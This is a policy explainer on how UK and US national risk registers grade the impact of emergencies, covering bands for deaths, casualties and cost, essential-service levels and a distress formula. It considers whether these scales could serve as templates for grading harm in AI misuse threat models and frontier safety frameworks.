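# National risk registers' impact scales as templates for grading AI harm

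## What is an impact scale, and why might AI threat models need one?

An impact scale is a table that sorts the expected consequences of an event into a small set of ordered grades. Governments use these scales to compare very different emergencies. They grade a flood, a cyberattack on a water company and an influenza pandemic by the damage each would do, so that officials can discuss which one deserves more preparation. People who study the misuse of artificial intelligence also have to judge how bad it would be if someone used an AI system to help carry out an attack, and they often use words such as "severe" or "catastrophic". Government scales are a possible template for grading this harm, though governments designed them for a different purpose.

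### What national risk registers are for

Emergency planners split risk into likelihood and impact. The Department of Homeland Security, in *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011), defines risk as the potential for an unwanted outcome, "as determined by its likelihood and the associated consequences". Likelihood is the chance that an event happens within a given period, or the number of times a year it happens. Impact, also called severity, is the harm the event does if it happens. A risk can be high on one and low on the other. In the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), a national power failure and a pandemic from an unknown pathogen both have the top grade for impact, but the government considers the power failure unlikely and gives the pandemic a 5 to 25% chance over five years.

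A national risk register is a government's list of emergencies the country should be ready for, with a likelihood and an impact for each. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of an internal document, the National Security Risk Assessment. The register covers 87 risks and eight linked scenarios, and is written for people who plan for emergencies in businesses, charities and public bodies. Much of what they might have to cope with is the same whatever the cause. A hospital without power needs a generator whether a storm or a saboteur cut the line. The UK government therefore prepares for what it calls common consequences, such as disrupted services and large numbers of sick people, and keeps stockpiles and response teams that would be useful in many emergencies.

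Each entry in the UK register describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of a risk after assessors have excluded highly unlikely variations. The Cabinet Office warns that these scenarios do not predict what is most likely to happen. The register covers acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a continuing problem that does damage over years, and analyses chronic risks separately by another method. It also requires the officials responsible for each acute risk to show how chronic risks make it worse. For example, it says AI can automate cyberattacks and lower the skill they require. Under this approach, the register would list an AI-assisted cyberattack as a cyberattack and treat AI as a factor that increases the risk.

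The nearest US counterpart is the Strategic National Risk Assessment of 2011. The Secretary of Homeland Security led it, with support from the offices of the Director of National Intelligence and the Attorney General, to identify the types of incident that most threatened the country and the capabilities needed against them. Most of the results are classified, but the department published an account of its method. In March 2025, the White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025) gave the national security adviser 240 days to coordinate a National Risk Register that would quantify risks to infrastructure and inform federal budgets, state and private investment, and the work of the intelligence agencies. The deadline passed in November 2025, and the White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), published the following June, still refers to the register as something to be put in place.

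### Bands and logarithmic steps

Suppose that a port city wants to grade accidents by the number of people they would kill, and draws up this table:

| Grade | Deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 9 |
| 2 | 10 to 99 |
| 3 | 100 to 999 |
| 4 | 1,000 to 9,999 |
| 5 | 10,000 or more |

Each row is a band, which consists of a grade and its lower and upper limits. The grades only give an order, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. For example, a ferry sinking that kills 40 people gets a 2 and an explosion that kills 4,000 gets a 4, although the explosion is a hundred times as deadly. Averaging the grades is misleading for the same reason. A grade 1 accident and a grade 5 accident average out at 3, but the grade 5 accident alone kills at least 10,000 people, while two grade 3 accidents together kill fewer than 2,000.

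The city's scale is also logarithmic, meaning each band starts at a fixed multiple (here, ten) of the one below it. If the bands rose in equal steps of 2,000 deaths, the ferry sinking and almost every other accident in the city's history would fall in the lowest band. With bands that grow tenfold, five are enough to separate a bus crash from a ferry sinking and still cover a catastrophe.

They also suit the quality of the estimates. Nobody can say to within a few dozen how many people would die in an attack of a kind that has never happened. If one assessor expects 200 deaths and another 700, they disagree by a factor of more than three and still both write down a 3. (Two others who expect 90 and 110 are nearly in agreement and end up a grade apart. Any scale with edges has this trouble, and wider bands only make it rarer.)

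Real scales are similarly coarse. The UK register's likelihood bands are divided at 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%, so each limit is five times the last, and one of its bands for deaths runs from 41 to 200. According to Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology*, participants discuss each hazard and then vote on its order of magnitude, from "limited" to "catastrophic". The US Department of Homeland Security compared events only to within an order of magnitude, and reported only differences large enough to remain clear despite the uncertainty in its data.

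### What an AI misuse threat model contains

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses "misuse" to mean cases in which an AI system helps a person cause harm. An AI misuse threat model states who could do this, by what route, and how great the harm would be. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes in its *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that threat modeling came from cybersecurity and national security.

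Threat models need to describe the attacker in more detail than they usually do. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) criticises developers for often leaving their assumptions about the attacker unstated, and proposes that they specify six things in advance: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The attacker's route is a chain of steps, and where every step has to succeed, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. An attacker with a 50% chance at each of four steps completes all of them about 6% of the time.

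Some researchers go on to attach numbers to the whole account. Murray and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the work as building scenarios and then estimating the likelihood and severity of the events in them, and they consider its application to AI to be in its infancy. For cyberattacks, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm a success would do. Anterola and colleagues merge the first two and write, for each route:

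expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of causing harm, or in the size of the harm, that is due to AI help. To estimate it, modellers calculate the expected harm from attackers with AI and subtract the expected harm from attackers without it. If attackers without AI make 50 attempts a year, with a 2% chance of success and ten deaths per success, the expected toll is ten deaths a year. If AI doubles the chance of success, the toll rises to 20, so the uplift is ten deaths a year. Barrett and colleagues call this efficacy uplift. They distinguish it from volume uplift, where AI allows more attacks, and from target uplift, where AI lets attackers reach larger and better defended victims. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop summary that discusses this work, uplift comes from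 new capabilities in some scenarios and from faster work or lower barriers to entry in others.

A single figure for expected harm combines likelihood and severity, which emergency planners want to see separately. If AI left the chance of success at 2% and doubled the deaths per successful attack instead, the expected toll would again be 20 a year. An event with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing 10,000 people has the same expected toll as a yearly crime that is certain to kill ten, but hospitals would prepare for the two differently. Registers put likelihood and impact on separate axes for this reason. An impact scale could likewise let a threat model grade the harm per success separately from the chance of success.

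Units are also a problem, because Anterola and colleagues measure harm in a unit specific to each field, which for cyberattacks is money. A modeller who counts dollars in one field and deaths in another cannot tell from the totals which harm is worse. For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a numerical limit. Choosing a band takes less precision than giving a number, so a band may be usable where a point estimate is not. But an assessor who cannot tell whether an attack would kill a hundred people or a hundred thousand cannot choose a band either.

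### Why "serious harm" is too vague to test against

AI companies decide which capabilities to test for partly by considering how much harm could result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the criteria that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses to select capabilities for close tracking. One criterion, "Severe", requires a plausible threat model that "would create severe harm". Unless a number defines "severe harm", this criterion doesn't settle which capabilities qualify. Some laws and company frameworks include a number, but the numbers differ. A severity threshold is a level of harm at which a law or framework calls for different treatment.

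The number of deaths in a threat scenario affects how testers evaluate a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes outcome-based thresholds, which set a limit on a model by specifying a scenario with an unacceptable outcome and testing how much the model would help a malicious user bring it about. If the scenario is a poisoning that kills ten people, the plausible culprit is one person with little training and a small budget, so testers would recruit novices and see whether they get further with the model than without it. If the poisoning kills ten thousand, the culprit would need large-scale production, a means of delivery, probably colleagues, and months of work without being noticed. Testers would then need different subjects and mostly different tasks.

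The baseline, meaning what people could do without AI, also varies with the scale of harm. Many people could already kill ten others, so a model may add little there. Very few could kill ten thousand, so even modest help might matter a great deal, though the task might also be too hard for the model to be of any use. A developer who reports "no meaningful uplift towards serious harm" could therefore be right about one of these crimes and wrong about the other.

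A threat model can name the attacker and still leave the scale of harm unclear. Zhang cites a February 2026 statement by the AI company Anthropic that it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. The statement is fairly exact about the attacker, but "weapons of mass destruction" covers both a chemical device that kills a dozen people and a nuclear one that kills a hundred thousand. Such vagueness can also affect competition between companies. Anterola and colleagues argue that when outsiders cannot compare or audit companies' thresholds, a company can adopt a weak one while claiming to be as careful as its competitors, which puts pressure on them to do the same.

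### Two tests for a borrowed feature

A feature of a government scale is worth borrowing if two assessors using it separately would give the same scenario the same grade, and if that grade would change a decision about an AI system.

A UK government method note, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in 2024, describes how a central team sends every department the same spreadsheet and guidance. Departments first agree on the reasonable worst case, then enter specific figures for each kind of harm. Without that agreement, one assessor might grade an ordinary flood and another the worst flood imaginable. Even with the same form and scenario, two officials can still enter different guesses for the same harm.

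As for the second test, AI companies have already tied some decisions to levels of danger. Zhang describes their safety frameworks as sets of if-then commitments, under which a company might, for example, restrict a model to verified users or withhold it from the public if it crosses a certain line. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public over cybersecurity concerns. A grade is useful to such a company if the grade above or below it would lead to a different action. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the files that let anyone run and alter it, needs the grade before release because nobody can recall the files afterwards.

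A scale that does better on one of these tests tends to do worse on the other. A single band from ten deaths to 10,000 would produce excellent agreement but would not distinguish the poisoner from the mass murderer. Narrower bands would separate more cases, but assessors would agree on fewer of them. A scale can also do well on the first test and fail the second because it grades the whole event, as registers do, when the decision concerns only the part that AI adds. Suppose that an attack would kill 300 people without AI and 500 with it. Any two assessors would grade both versions 3 on the port city's scale, so the grade would not reflect the 200 additional deaths.

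## How does the UK register score the impact of a risk?

The UK's published scale would also give those two attacks the same grade, because 300 and 500 deaths both fall in its band from 201 to 1,000. Officials work out the grades in the National Security Risk Assessment, the classified document behind the register. A government department describes an emergency and estimates each kind of harm separately. Officials at the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the assessment, turn the estimates into scores from 0 to 5 and combine them into one overall score. Experts challenge the figures, and the emergency then appears as a dot on a chart of likelihood against impact.

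### Which emergencies get a score

Each risk has an owner. In the Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019), for example, the health department owned pandemic influenza and the environment department owned animal disease. Owners can propose new risks, which a cross-government steering group considers.

The 2019 assessment covered accidents and natural hazards with at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year, according to the method note that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry released. An older note from around 2016, another exhibit of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), sets the minimum for hazards at 1 in 20,000 over five years, which is the same yearly rate. For attacks, the 2019 assessment required credible evidence that someone had the intent and the ability to carry one out, and that the country was vulnerable to it. The harm also had to be large enough, and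 a scenario that scored 0 on several kinds of harm was unlikely to be included.

The steering group also asked whether a proposed scenario would have consequences that the existing risks did not. Around 2016 the assessment had one entry for an explosive attack on a crowded place, because separate entries for a shopping centre and a street would have described much the same deaths, injuries and damage. Similarly, an AI-assisted cyberattack would come under the existing entries for cyberattacks. In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk.

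Officials could also exclude a risk from the register because they had too little evidence to assess it, and they then kept it under review. A risk's absence from the register therefore doesn't mean that officials thought it small.

### Deciding what counts as one event

A scenario has to be specific enough for assessors to estimate the damage but general enough to represent similar emergencies. The older UK Covid-19 Inquiry exhibit gives the example of a flood that affects up to 360,000 properties for up to 14 days. Assessors can use those two figures to start estimating how many people would need shelter and how much repairs would cost. A terrorism scenario would need to be narrower than "terrorism" but broader than an attack with a particular explosive at a particular site.

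Officials also had to decide where one event ends and another begins. They treated an attack like the one on Mumbai in 2008, which lasted more than 24 hours, as a single event because it had one source and happened in one area. A pandemic also counts as a single event, however many people catch the disease.

Anyone who grades AI misuse will need a rule like this. Suppose that a hundred people who don't know each other use the same AI model to plan attacks that each kill five. Each attack gets a 1 for deaths on the UK scale if it is counted separately, but all of them counted as one event with 500 deaths get a 4. Under the UK rule, the attacks seem to be separate events, since the attackers share neither a place nor a plan. But one could argue that the model is their single source, a possibility that the officials who wrote the rule had no reason to consider.

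### The seven dimensions

Once the scenario is fixed, the owner estimates its effects under seven impact dimensions, which are kinds of harm that assessors score separately. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) lists them as follows:

| Dimension | Examples of what assessors consider |
|---|---|
| Human welfare | Deaths, injuries, illness, mental health, evacuation and shelter |
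| Behaviour | Changes in how people act, public outrage |
| Essential services | Disruption to transport, health care, water, energy and others |
| Economy | Economic damage, including lost working hours |
| Environment | Damage to the environment |
| Security | Effects on police, armed forces, borders and criminal justice |
| International | Damage to foreign relations, breaches of international law, displacement of people |

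Most dimensions contain several indicators, the quantities that the department has to estimate. In 2019 the indicators for human welfare included deaths in the UK, casualties in the UK, harm to British nationals abroad and the number of people who would need somewhere to stay. The economy had only one, the cost to the UK. Each indicator gets a score from 0 to 5 based on the scope, scale and duration of the harm (roughly, how far it spreads, how bad it is and how long it lasts).

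The dimensions have changed over time. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register Of Civil Emergencies* (2017) has five criteria: deaths, casualties, social disruption, economic damage and psychological impact. Deaths and casualties each had their own score, but they now contribute to one of seven scores. An event that kills many people and does little else could be rated differently under the two systems, depending on how officials combine the scores.

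The way departments share the work has changed too. Around 2016, one or two departments led the scoring of each kind of social disruption, whoever owned the risk. The health department led on access to health care, and the Home Office and the Ministry of Justice led on disruption to the courts. This helps with consistency because the same people judge a loss of hospital care, whether a flood or a strike causes it. By 2019, the owner of each risk filled in the whole form, with advice from specialists. That probably makes it easier to keep figures consistent within a scenario, but harder to keep the hospital figures consistent across scenarios.

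### The published bands

The UK government publishes bands for three of the indicators, and printed the same table in 2023 and in its UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025):

| Score | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
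| 5 | More than 1,000 | More than 2,000 | Tens of billions |

The limits seem to be the same in the 2026 edition. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that a "moderate" risk in that edition means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions.

The upper limits of the bands for deaths are 8, 40, 200 and 1,000, each five times the last, while the bands for cost grow tenfold. The score for deaths therefore tends to rise faster than the score for cost as an event gets bigger. If an attack becomes ten times larger in every respect, its cost score rises by one. Its score for deaths also rises by one if the toll goes from 10 to 100, but by two if it goes from 5 to 50.

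The casualty bands overlap, since 17 and 18 appear in both bands 1 and 2, and 400 appears in both 3 and 4. This looks like a slip, but it can affect a score. The Cabinet Office's 2017 register records that the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States caused five deaths and 17 casualties. An assessor using the published table could give that attack either a 1 or a 2 for casualties.

Deaths and casualties from the same event can also get very different scores. In 1995 Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent on the Tokyo underground, causing 13 deaths and at least 6,300 casualties by the Cabinet Office count, which is a 2 for deaths and a 5 for casualties. A threat model that counted only deaths would put this attack in the same band as a bad coach crash, although thousands of people needed medical attention. The table's casualty limits are only about twice its limits for deaths, so an attack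 that injures far more people than it kills will usually score higher on casualties. Anyone who borrows the bands therefore has to define a casualty carefully. The UK government includes illness and mental health effects as well as injury, and a looser or stricter definition could easily move an attack by a band.

### Grading the loss of essential services

The essential services dimension covers transport, health care, education, financial services, food, water, energy, emergency services, telecommunications and government services. To grade a disruption, assessors need to consider how many people lose the service and for how long. The fullest public examples are in the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2020), which has levels from A to E. With 1 for A and 5 for E, the examples for health care and electricity are:

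| Level | Health and care services | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% of the population without them for 6 hours | More than 10,000 people affected for over 18 hours |
| 2 | 2% for 12 hours | More than 100,000 for over 18 hours |
| 3 | 10% for 12 hours | More than 300,000 for over 18 hours |
| 4 | 20% for 7 days | 1 million for over 18 hours |
| 5 | 40% for 30 days | The whole country for any period, or a region for over a week |

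The health and care examples give both the number of people affected and the length of the disruption, and multiplying the two gives a rough size for each level. For every 100 people in the country, the lost care comes to a quarter of a day at level 1, then 1 day, 5 days, 140 days and 1,200 days. These steps are much less regular than the ones for deaths. Level 3 is five times level 2, but level 4 is 28 times level 3. If a cyberattack closed health services to 10% of the population for three days, the loss would be 30 days per 100 people, which is so far from the examples for both level 3 and level 4 that two assessors could reasonably disagree about its level.

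The electricity indicator instead keeps the duration at 18 hours and raises the number of people affected at each level except the top one, which depends on the area affected. A blackout of the whole country scores 5 on this indicator however short it is. This may be because a national failure also quickly stops water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications, as the UK government warns in its 2026 guide.

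The UK government has also published examples for some less tangible harms. In 2020, evacuating 50 people over three days was an example of level 1, and evacuating 100,000 was an example of level 5. Examples of contamination ranged from one building for up to a month to a city or region for more than five years. For public perception, it used the number of people who would feel more vulnerable, from small numbers at level 1 to a significant proportion of the population at level 5. The government warned that these examples were not criteria a risk had to meet, because the effects of a single emergency often fall at different levels.

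### What the public cannot see

The National Security Risk Assessment is classified, and the UK government publishes only a selection of its scales. The 2020 examples include no bands for water, food, transport or telecommunications. The registers describe only in general terms how the scores are combined. A modeller outside government could copy the bands for deaths, casualties and cost and approximate those for health care and electricity, but would have to invent the rest.

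Some results are also secret. In the introduction to the 2023 register, the deputy prime minister said the government left out information only for specific reasons, such as national security or commercial confidentiality. Officials put the most sensitive risks into groups and plot the average position of each group. In 2025, for instance, a single dot stood for conventional attacks on several kinds of infrastructure. If one attack in such a group scored 5 and another 1, readers would see a 3 and could not tell that the group included a catastrophe. AI developers who keep their most dangerous scenarios secret face the same choice between withholding a grade and publishing only a group average.

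### Expert challenge and the matrix

Before a score becomes final, experts from government, industry, charities and universities review the evidence. In 2019, some expert groups covered subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and others covered kinds of harm, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. In 2023, the UK government also had a group for effects on vulnerable people. A group that looks at one kind of harm across many scenarios can notice when two departments have used the same scale differently, which a specialist in floods or explosives may miss.

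Experts advise on the estimate, but the department that owns the risk makes the final decision. Under the rules of around 2016, the department could reject a recommendation but had to give a clear reason, and the Cabinet Office monitored what happened to each recommendation. This is a modest safeguard, since it leaves a record of the disagreement but still lets the department keep its estimate.

Officials then plot the overall impact score against likelihood on a matrix. For accidents and natural hazards, likelihood means the chance that the reasonable worst case happens at least once in five years. For attacks, the period is two years, because these threats change faster. A flood with a 10% chance in five years and an attack with a 10% chance in two years therefore appear in the same column, although the attack is about two and a half times as likely in any given year. An AI threat model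 that borrowed the matrix would have to state the period as well as the percentage.

Each score also has a confidence rating, which depends on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis and outside events that could change the score. On the page for an individual risk, lines extend from the dot to show the uncertainty. The combined matrix has no such lines, so a score based on decades of flood records looks the same as one based on informed guesswork. In the 2019 assessment, the Cabinet Office warned that officials were usually less confident about attacks than about hazards with a long history, and told readers not to let a risk's position or colour on the matrix dictate strategy.

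### How loss of drinking water went from 1 to 5

In the 2023 and 2025 registers, the failure of water infrastructure or loss of drinking water had an impact score of 1, labelled "Minor", the same as an outbreak of the plant disease *Xylella fastidiosa*. In July 2026 the UK government raised the water risk's score to 5, the same as a pandemic. On the scale for deaths, a score of 1 means at most eight deaths and a score of 5 means more than 1,000. The government explained that further analysis had found much larger effects on essential services than officials had expected, and did not suggest that the water supply had become more fragile.

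The older scenario, in the Cabinet Office's *Water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water*, already involved the sudden loss of piped water across a region, or contamination so bad that boiling would not make the water safe. One or more treatment works would fail, and companies would have little ability to bring in water from elsewhere. Schools, hospitals and prisons would struggle until supplies returned. But companies were supposed to provide an alternative supply within 24 hours, serving vulnerable people first.

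The score may depend heavily on whether that plan works. If tankers and bottled water arrive within a day, the worst of the disruption is short, which would help explain a low score. In the 2026 guide, the UK government warns that the usual response could be overwhelmed if hundreds of thousands of customers lost water, or if the outage lasted weeks or months, and that officials might then consider moving people to areas with water. The government has not published the new analysis, so this is only a possible explanation for the change. If it is right, the score could rise by four bands without any change in the description of the accident.

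The UK had already had a long water outage before 2026. According to UK government guidance on natural hazards and infrastructure, the floods of summer 2007 put the Mythe water treatment works out of action and left 350,000 people without drinking water for 17 days. That was about 0.6% of the population. If the examples for health care applied to water, this outage would be hard to place, because it affected fewer people than the example for the lowest level but lasted longer than the example for level 4. Scales that combine the number of people affected with duration need a rule for harms that affect few people for a long time, and the published examples do not include one.

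The risk's likelihood also rose, from below 5% in 2025 to the 5 to 25% band in 2026. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), from a professional body for business continuity, therefore lists loss of drinking water and a pandemic as the two most severe risks in the register. The government's guide explains the change in impact but not the change in likelihood.

The same edition has a new entry for a cyberattack on a water company, with an impact score of 3, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The company would be unable to monitor or control its own systems, and recovery could take several months. The two-band difference from the other scenario may be reasonable, since an attack on one company could affect fewer people. But a reader looking up how bad it is to lose drinking water will find two scores, and will have to compare the scenarios in detail to see why they differ.

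Few scores change this much. Most of the changes that the UK government listed for 2025 were revisions to the text, and where a score did change, it moved by one band. African swine fever, for example, went from an impact of 2 to 3. In 2019, storms, heavy snow and pandemic influenza all moved on the matrix because the method had improved, not because of anything about the emergencies themselves. The water case is extreme, but it concerned a familiar system with a regulator, a recent precedent and a written response plan. Modellers have none of these for most AI misuse scenarios. A grade for an AI-assisted attack should come with its assumptions, especially those about how well the response would work, so that others can tell which ones would change the grade if they were wrong.

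### The trouble with one scenario per risk

Each department used to grade its risk from a single reasonable worst case. This made the risks easier to compare, and for some purposes leaving out other versions of a risk did little harm. For example, the Cabinet Office uses the scenarios to work out planning assumptions, which are the largest consequences of each kind that the country should prepare for. In an illustration from 2019, an industrial accident causes 200 casualties, a terrorist attack 400, public disorder 50 and a flood 1,000, so planners prepare for 1,000. They would have prepared for the same number even if a version of the industrial accident with 600 casualties had been missed.

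The single scenario causes more trouble when people want to know how serious each risk is. In the 2019 assessment, the Cabinet Office noted that some scenarios were much more specific than others, and that a single scenario could hide the combined chance of many similar events. For example, an outbreak of foot and mouth disease might be unlikely, while an outbreak of some exotic animal disease was much more likely. Suppose ten such diseases each have an independent 3% chance of an outbreak. Each belongs in the 1 to 5% band, but the chance of at least one outbreak is about 26%, which is in the highest band. A developer would underestimate risk in the same way if it wrote a threat model for one toxin and ignored nine others that an AI model could help someone make. The Cabinet Office also found it hard to write a worst case for chronic risks, which do harm every day.

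Outside critics raised a different objection in a Professional Security article, asking what "reasonable" means in a reasonable worst case and whether the department that owns a risk should be the one to decide. They had good grounds for asking, because the department may also have to pay for the preparations, which gives it a reason to choose a milder scenario. AI companies that write their own threat models are in a similar position, because a milder scenario may let them release a model sooner.

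Resilience First (2021), a business network, argued that the separate entries in the 2020 register made it harder to see how one failure sets off others. Officials did record linked risks, such as storms that lead to flooding, and compound risks, such as cold weather that makes a fuel shortage worse. But they scored only single events, so two emergencies at once had no combined score. This could be a serious gap for AI misuse, since one attacker might use the same tools against a hospital and its power supply on the same day.

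The pandemic strengthened these criticisms. Before 2023 the register's pandemic scenario was an influenza-like illness, on the assumption that a plan for influenza would also help against other airborne diseases. The Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, recommended that the government stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range. Around 2016 the register had already included two alternatives to each risk's main scenario, one more harmful and less likely and the other less harmful and more likely, but the main scenario determined the risk's position on the matrix.

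The UK government reported in its 2025 register that it had begun to use multiple, varied scenarios and now updates the assessment whenever new evidence appears, instead of every two years. Some entries now have separate scenarios where the consequences or the plans needed would be very different, as with coastal, river and surface water flooding. In June 2025, the UK government (2025) told the Inquiry that it had made extensive reforms to the assessment and needed to go further.

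The matrix still makes it easy to overlook the range. A new entry in 2026 covers digital failures like the worldwide IT outage of July 2024. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the impact of such a failure could be anything from moderate to catastrophic, which on the scale for deaths would run from 41 to more than 1,000. The government's combined matrix shows the risk as a single number in the row for impact 4.

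## How did the US assessment measure harm without a single score?

For the Strategic National Risk Assessment of 2011, analysts at the Department of Homeland Security estimated six kinds of harm for each event and reported them separately, because the National Research Council had advised the department not to merge them into a single score. Most of the results are quantities, such as 29,000 people forced from their homes by a flood, whereas a UK official would enter a score from 0 to 5. The method and the unclassified figures are in *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2011* (2015), which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) prepared after taking over the project.

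### Twenty-three events with different entry rules

The department's unit of analysis was the national-level event, meaning an event of a defined type that could test the country's preparedness. Analysts chose 23 of them: nine natural hazards, four kinds of accident and ten kinds of attack. About half had to do a minimum amount of harm to count, and the minimum varied:

| Event | Entry rule |
|---|---|
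| Flood, earthquake, hurricane or wildfire | More than $100 million in direct economic loss |
| Dam failure | At least one death |
| Accidental food contamination | At least 100 people in hospital and a response by several states |
| Armed assault or explosives attack | At least one death or injury |
| Cyber event affecting data | At least $1 billion in losses |
| Cyber event affecting physical infrastructure | At least one death or $100 million in losses |
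| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | No minimum |

The analysts found setting these thresholds among the hardest parts of the project. Food poisoning kills about 3,000 Americans a year and hospitalizes 128,000, but hospitals and health inspectors deal with it routinely, so the analysts counted only exceptional outbreaks. Their figures for food contamination are therefore about a hundredth of the national totals. But they counted any attack with a chemical weapon, even if it hurt nobody. AI-assisted fraud would raise the same problem, since most cases are small and police and banks handle them every day.

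Some reviewers thought the thresholds were too low for events meant to be catastrophic. The analysts kept them partly because higher thresholds would have left too few past events to learn from. They also showed that the choice of threshold matters less for some purposes than for others. In their example, ten accidents over ten years kill 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 9 and 200 people. With a threshold of one death, all ten accidents count, which gives one accident a year and an average of 22.5 deaths a year. With a threshold of 100 deaths, only the last accident counts, which gives one accident in ten years and an average of 20 deaths a year.

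The yearly death toll hardly changes, but the average accident becomes almost nine times as large, which would move it from a 2 to a 3 on the UK scale. None of the accidents killed close to the average of 22.5 people, so a hospital that prepared for that number would be planning for an accident unlike any that happened. Anyone comparing the severity of two AI misuse scenarios should first check that both averages use the same minimum.

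### The six measures

The estimates for a hurricane show what a result looked like:

| Measure | Low | Best | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0 | 26 | 1,200 |
| Injuries and illnesses | 0 | 650 | 30,000 |
| Direct economic loss | $100 million | $5.7 billion | $92 billion |
| People displaced | 430 | 520,000 | 5 million |
| People with significant distress | 220 | 260,000 | 2.5 million |
| Environmental impact | – | Moderate | – |

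For natural hazards, the best estimate was usually the average of past events, and the low and high estimates were the extremes on record. For attacks with few or no precedents, analysts used models and took the 5th and 95th percentiles as the low and high estimates, which leaves a 5% chance that an attack would be worse than the high estimate.

The injury figures are less reliable than they look. Records of hurricane injuries are poor, so analysts filled the table's second row by multiplying the deaths in the first row by 25, a ratio from a study of Hurricane Andrew in 1992. The measure also gives a week of influenza the same weight as permanent lung damage from a chemical leak.

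Direct economic loss covers clean-up, physical destruction, interrupted business, medical costs and the spending lost when people die. Analysts counted that lost spending as an estimated $42,500 per death and deliberately put no price on life itself. A thousand deaths would add $42.5 million, less than half of what a flood had to cost to be included in the assessment.

The measure leaves out indirect losses, such as those of a damaged factory's suppliers, and induced losses, such as reduced spending by the households of workers at the factory or its suppliers. *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2011* says these omitted losses are often larger than the direct ones. If an AI-assisted cyberattack closed a port for a month, the measure would include the port's lost business but not the losses of factories waiting for parts. The direct figures are also not fully comparable, because those for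 floods and wildfires cover little besides property and crops, while those for hurricanes may include some indirect losses.

Social displacement is the number of people forced to leave home for two days or longer. The best estimate for a nuclear attack is 2 million, and for a pandemic it is zero, since a stay in hospital does not count. A family that spends three nights in a school hall counts the same as one that permanently loses its house. Some estimates rest on weak evidence. For a biological attack, the best estimate of 1,800 people comes from an evacuation during a tuberculosis outbreak in East Timor in 1999. Experts who advised the project called that figure arbitrary and said the true number could be far higher if a large area needed decontamination.

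Environmental impact is the only one of the six measures that works like a UK score. Experts convened by the Environmental Protection Agency gave each event one of four grades, from minimal to high, and a second choice in case the first was wrong. For hurricanes, the second choice was "high". The experts considered the area affected and the severity of the damage, but left out cities and human health. The grades have no numerical limits, so a different group could easily have set the boundaries between them differently.

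### A formula for distress

The department had never before tried to include psychological harm in a national risk assessment. Research on disasters suggested that the type of event matters less than how many people it kills, hurts or uproots. Experts therefore proposed a formula that uses three of the other measures:

N = C × (5 × deaths + injuries + ½ × displaced)

N is the number of people with significant distress, meaning distress bad enough to interfere with daily life. C is a factor for how unfamiliar or dreaded the event is, ranging from 1.0 for events such as floods and influenza to 1.3 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks.

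Suppose a chemical attack kills 100 people, injures 1,000 and displaces 10,000. The deaths contribute 500, the injuries 1,000 and the displacement 5,000, for a total of 6,500. Multiplying by 1.3 gives 8,450 people with significant distress. The experts suggested treating anything below 50,000 as low and anything above a million as high, so this attack would rate as low. They also estimated that four in five distressed people recover, which would leave about 1,690 with lasting problems.

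The distress formula treats one death as equal to five injuries or ten displaced people. The department declined to merge different harms, but this measure merges three of them, so a reader who treats the six measures as separate evidence will count deaths twice. The distress estimate for a hurricane is almost exactly half the number of people displaced. For a pandemic it is 78 million, roughly the number of Americans who would catch influenza in the department's scenario, most of whom would recover fully.

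The distress formula also measures fear badly. The department set no minimum for several kinds of attack because an attack that hurts few people can still frighten the whole country. But if nobody is killed, injured or displaced, the formula gives zero, whatever the value of C. A failed nerve agent attack could therefore qualify as a national-level event because of its psychological impact, yet score zero for distress.

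The analysts acknowledged that they had no time to test the formula's weights or to check how much the results depended on them. They also acknowledged that the formula ignores lost jobs and savings, as well as how long distress lasts. The experts who proposed it urged "extreme caution" in using the results. Caution was warranted, since specialists had greatly overestimated how many New Yorkers would suffer lasting distress after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

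### From harm to yearly risk

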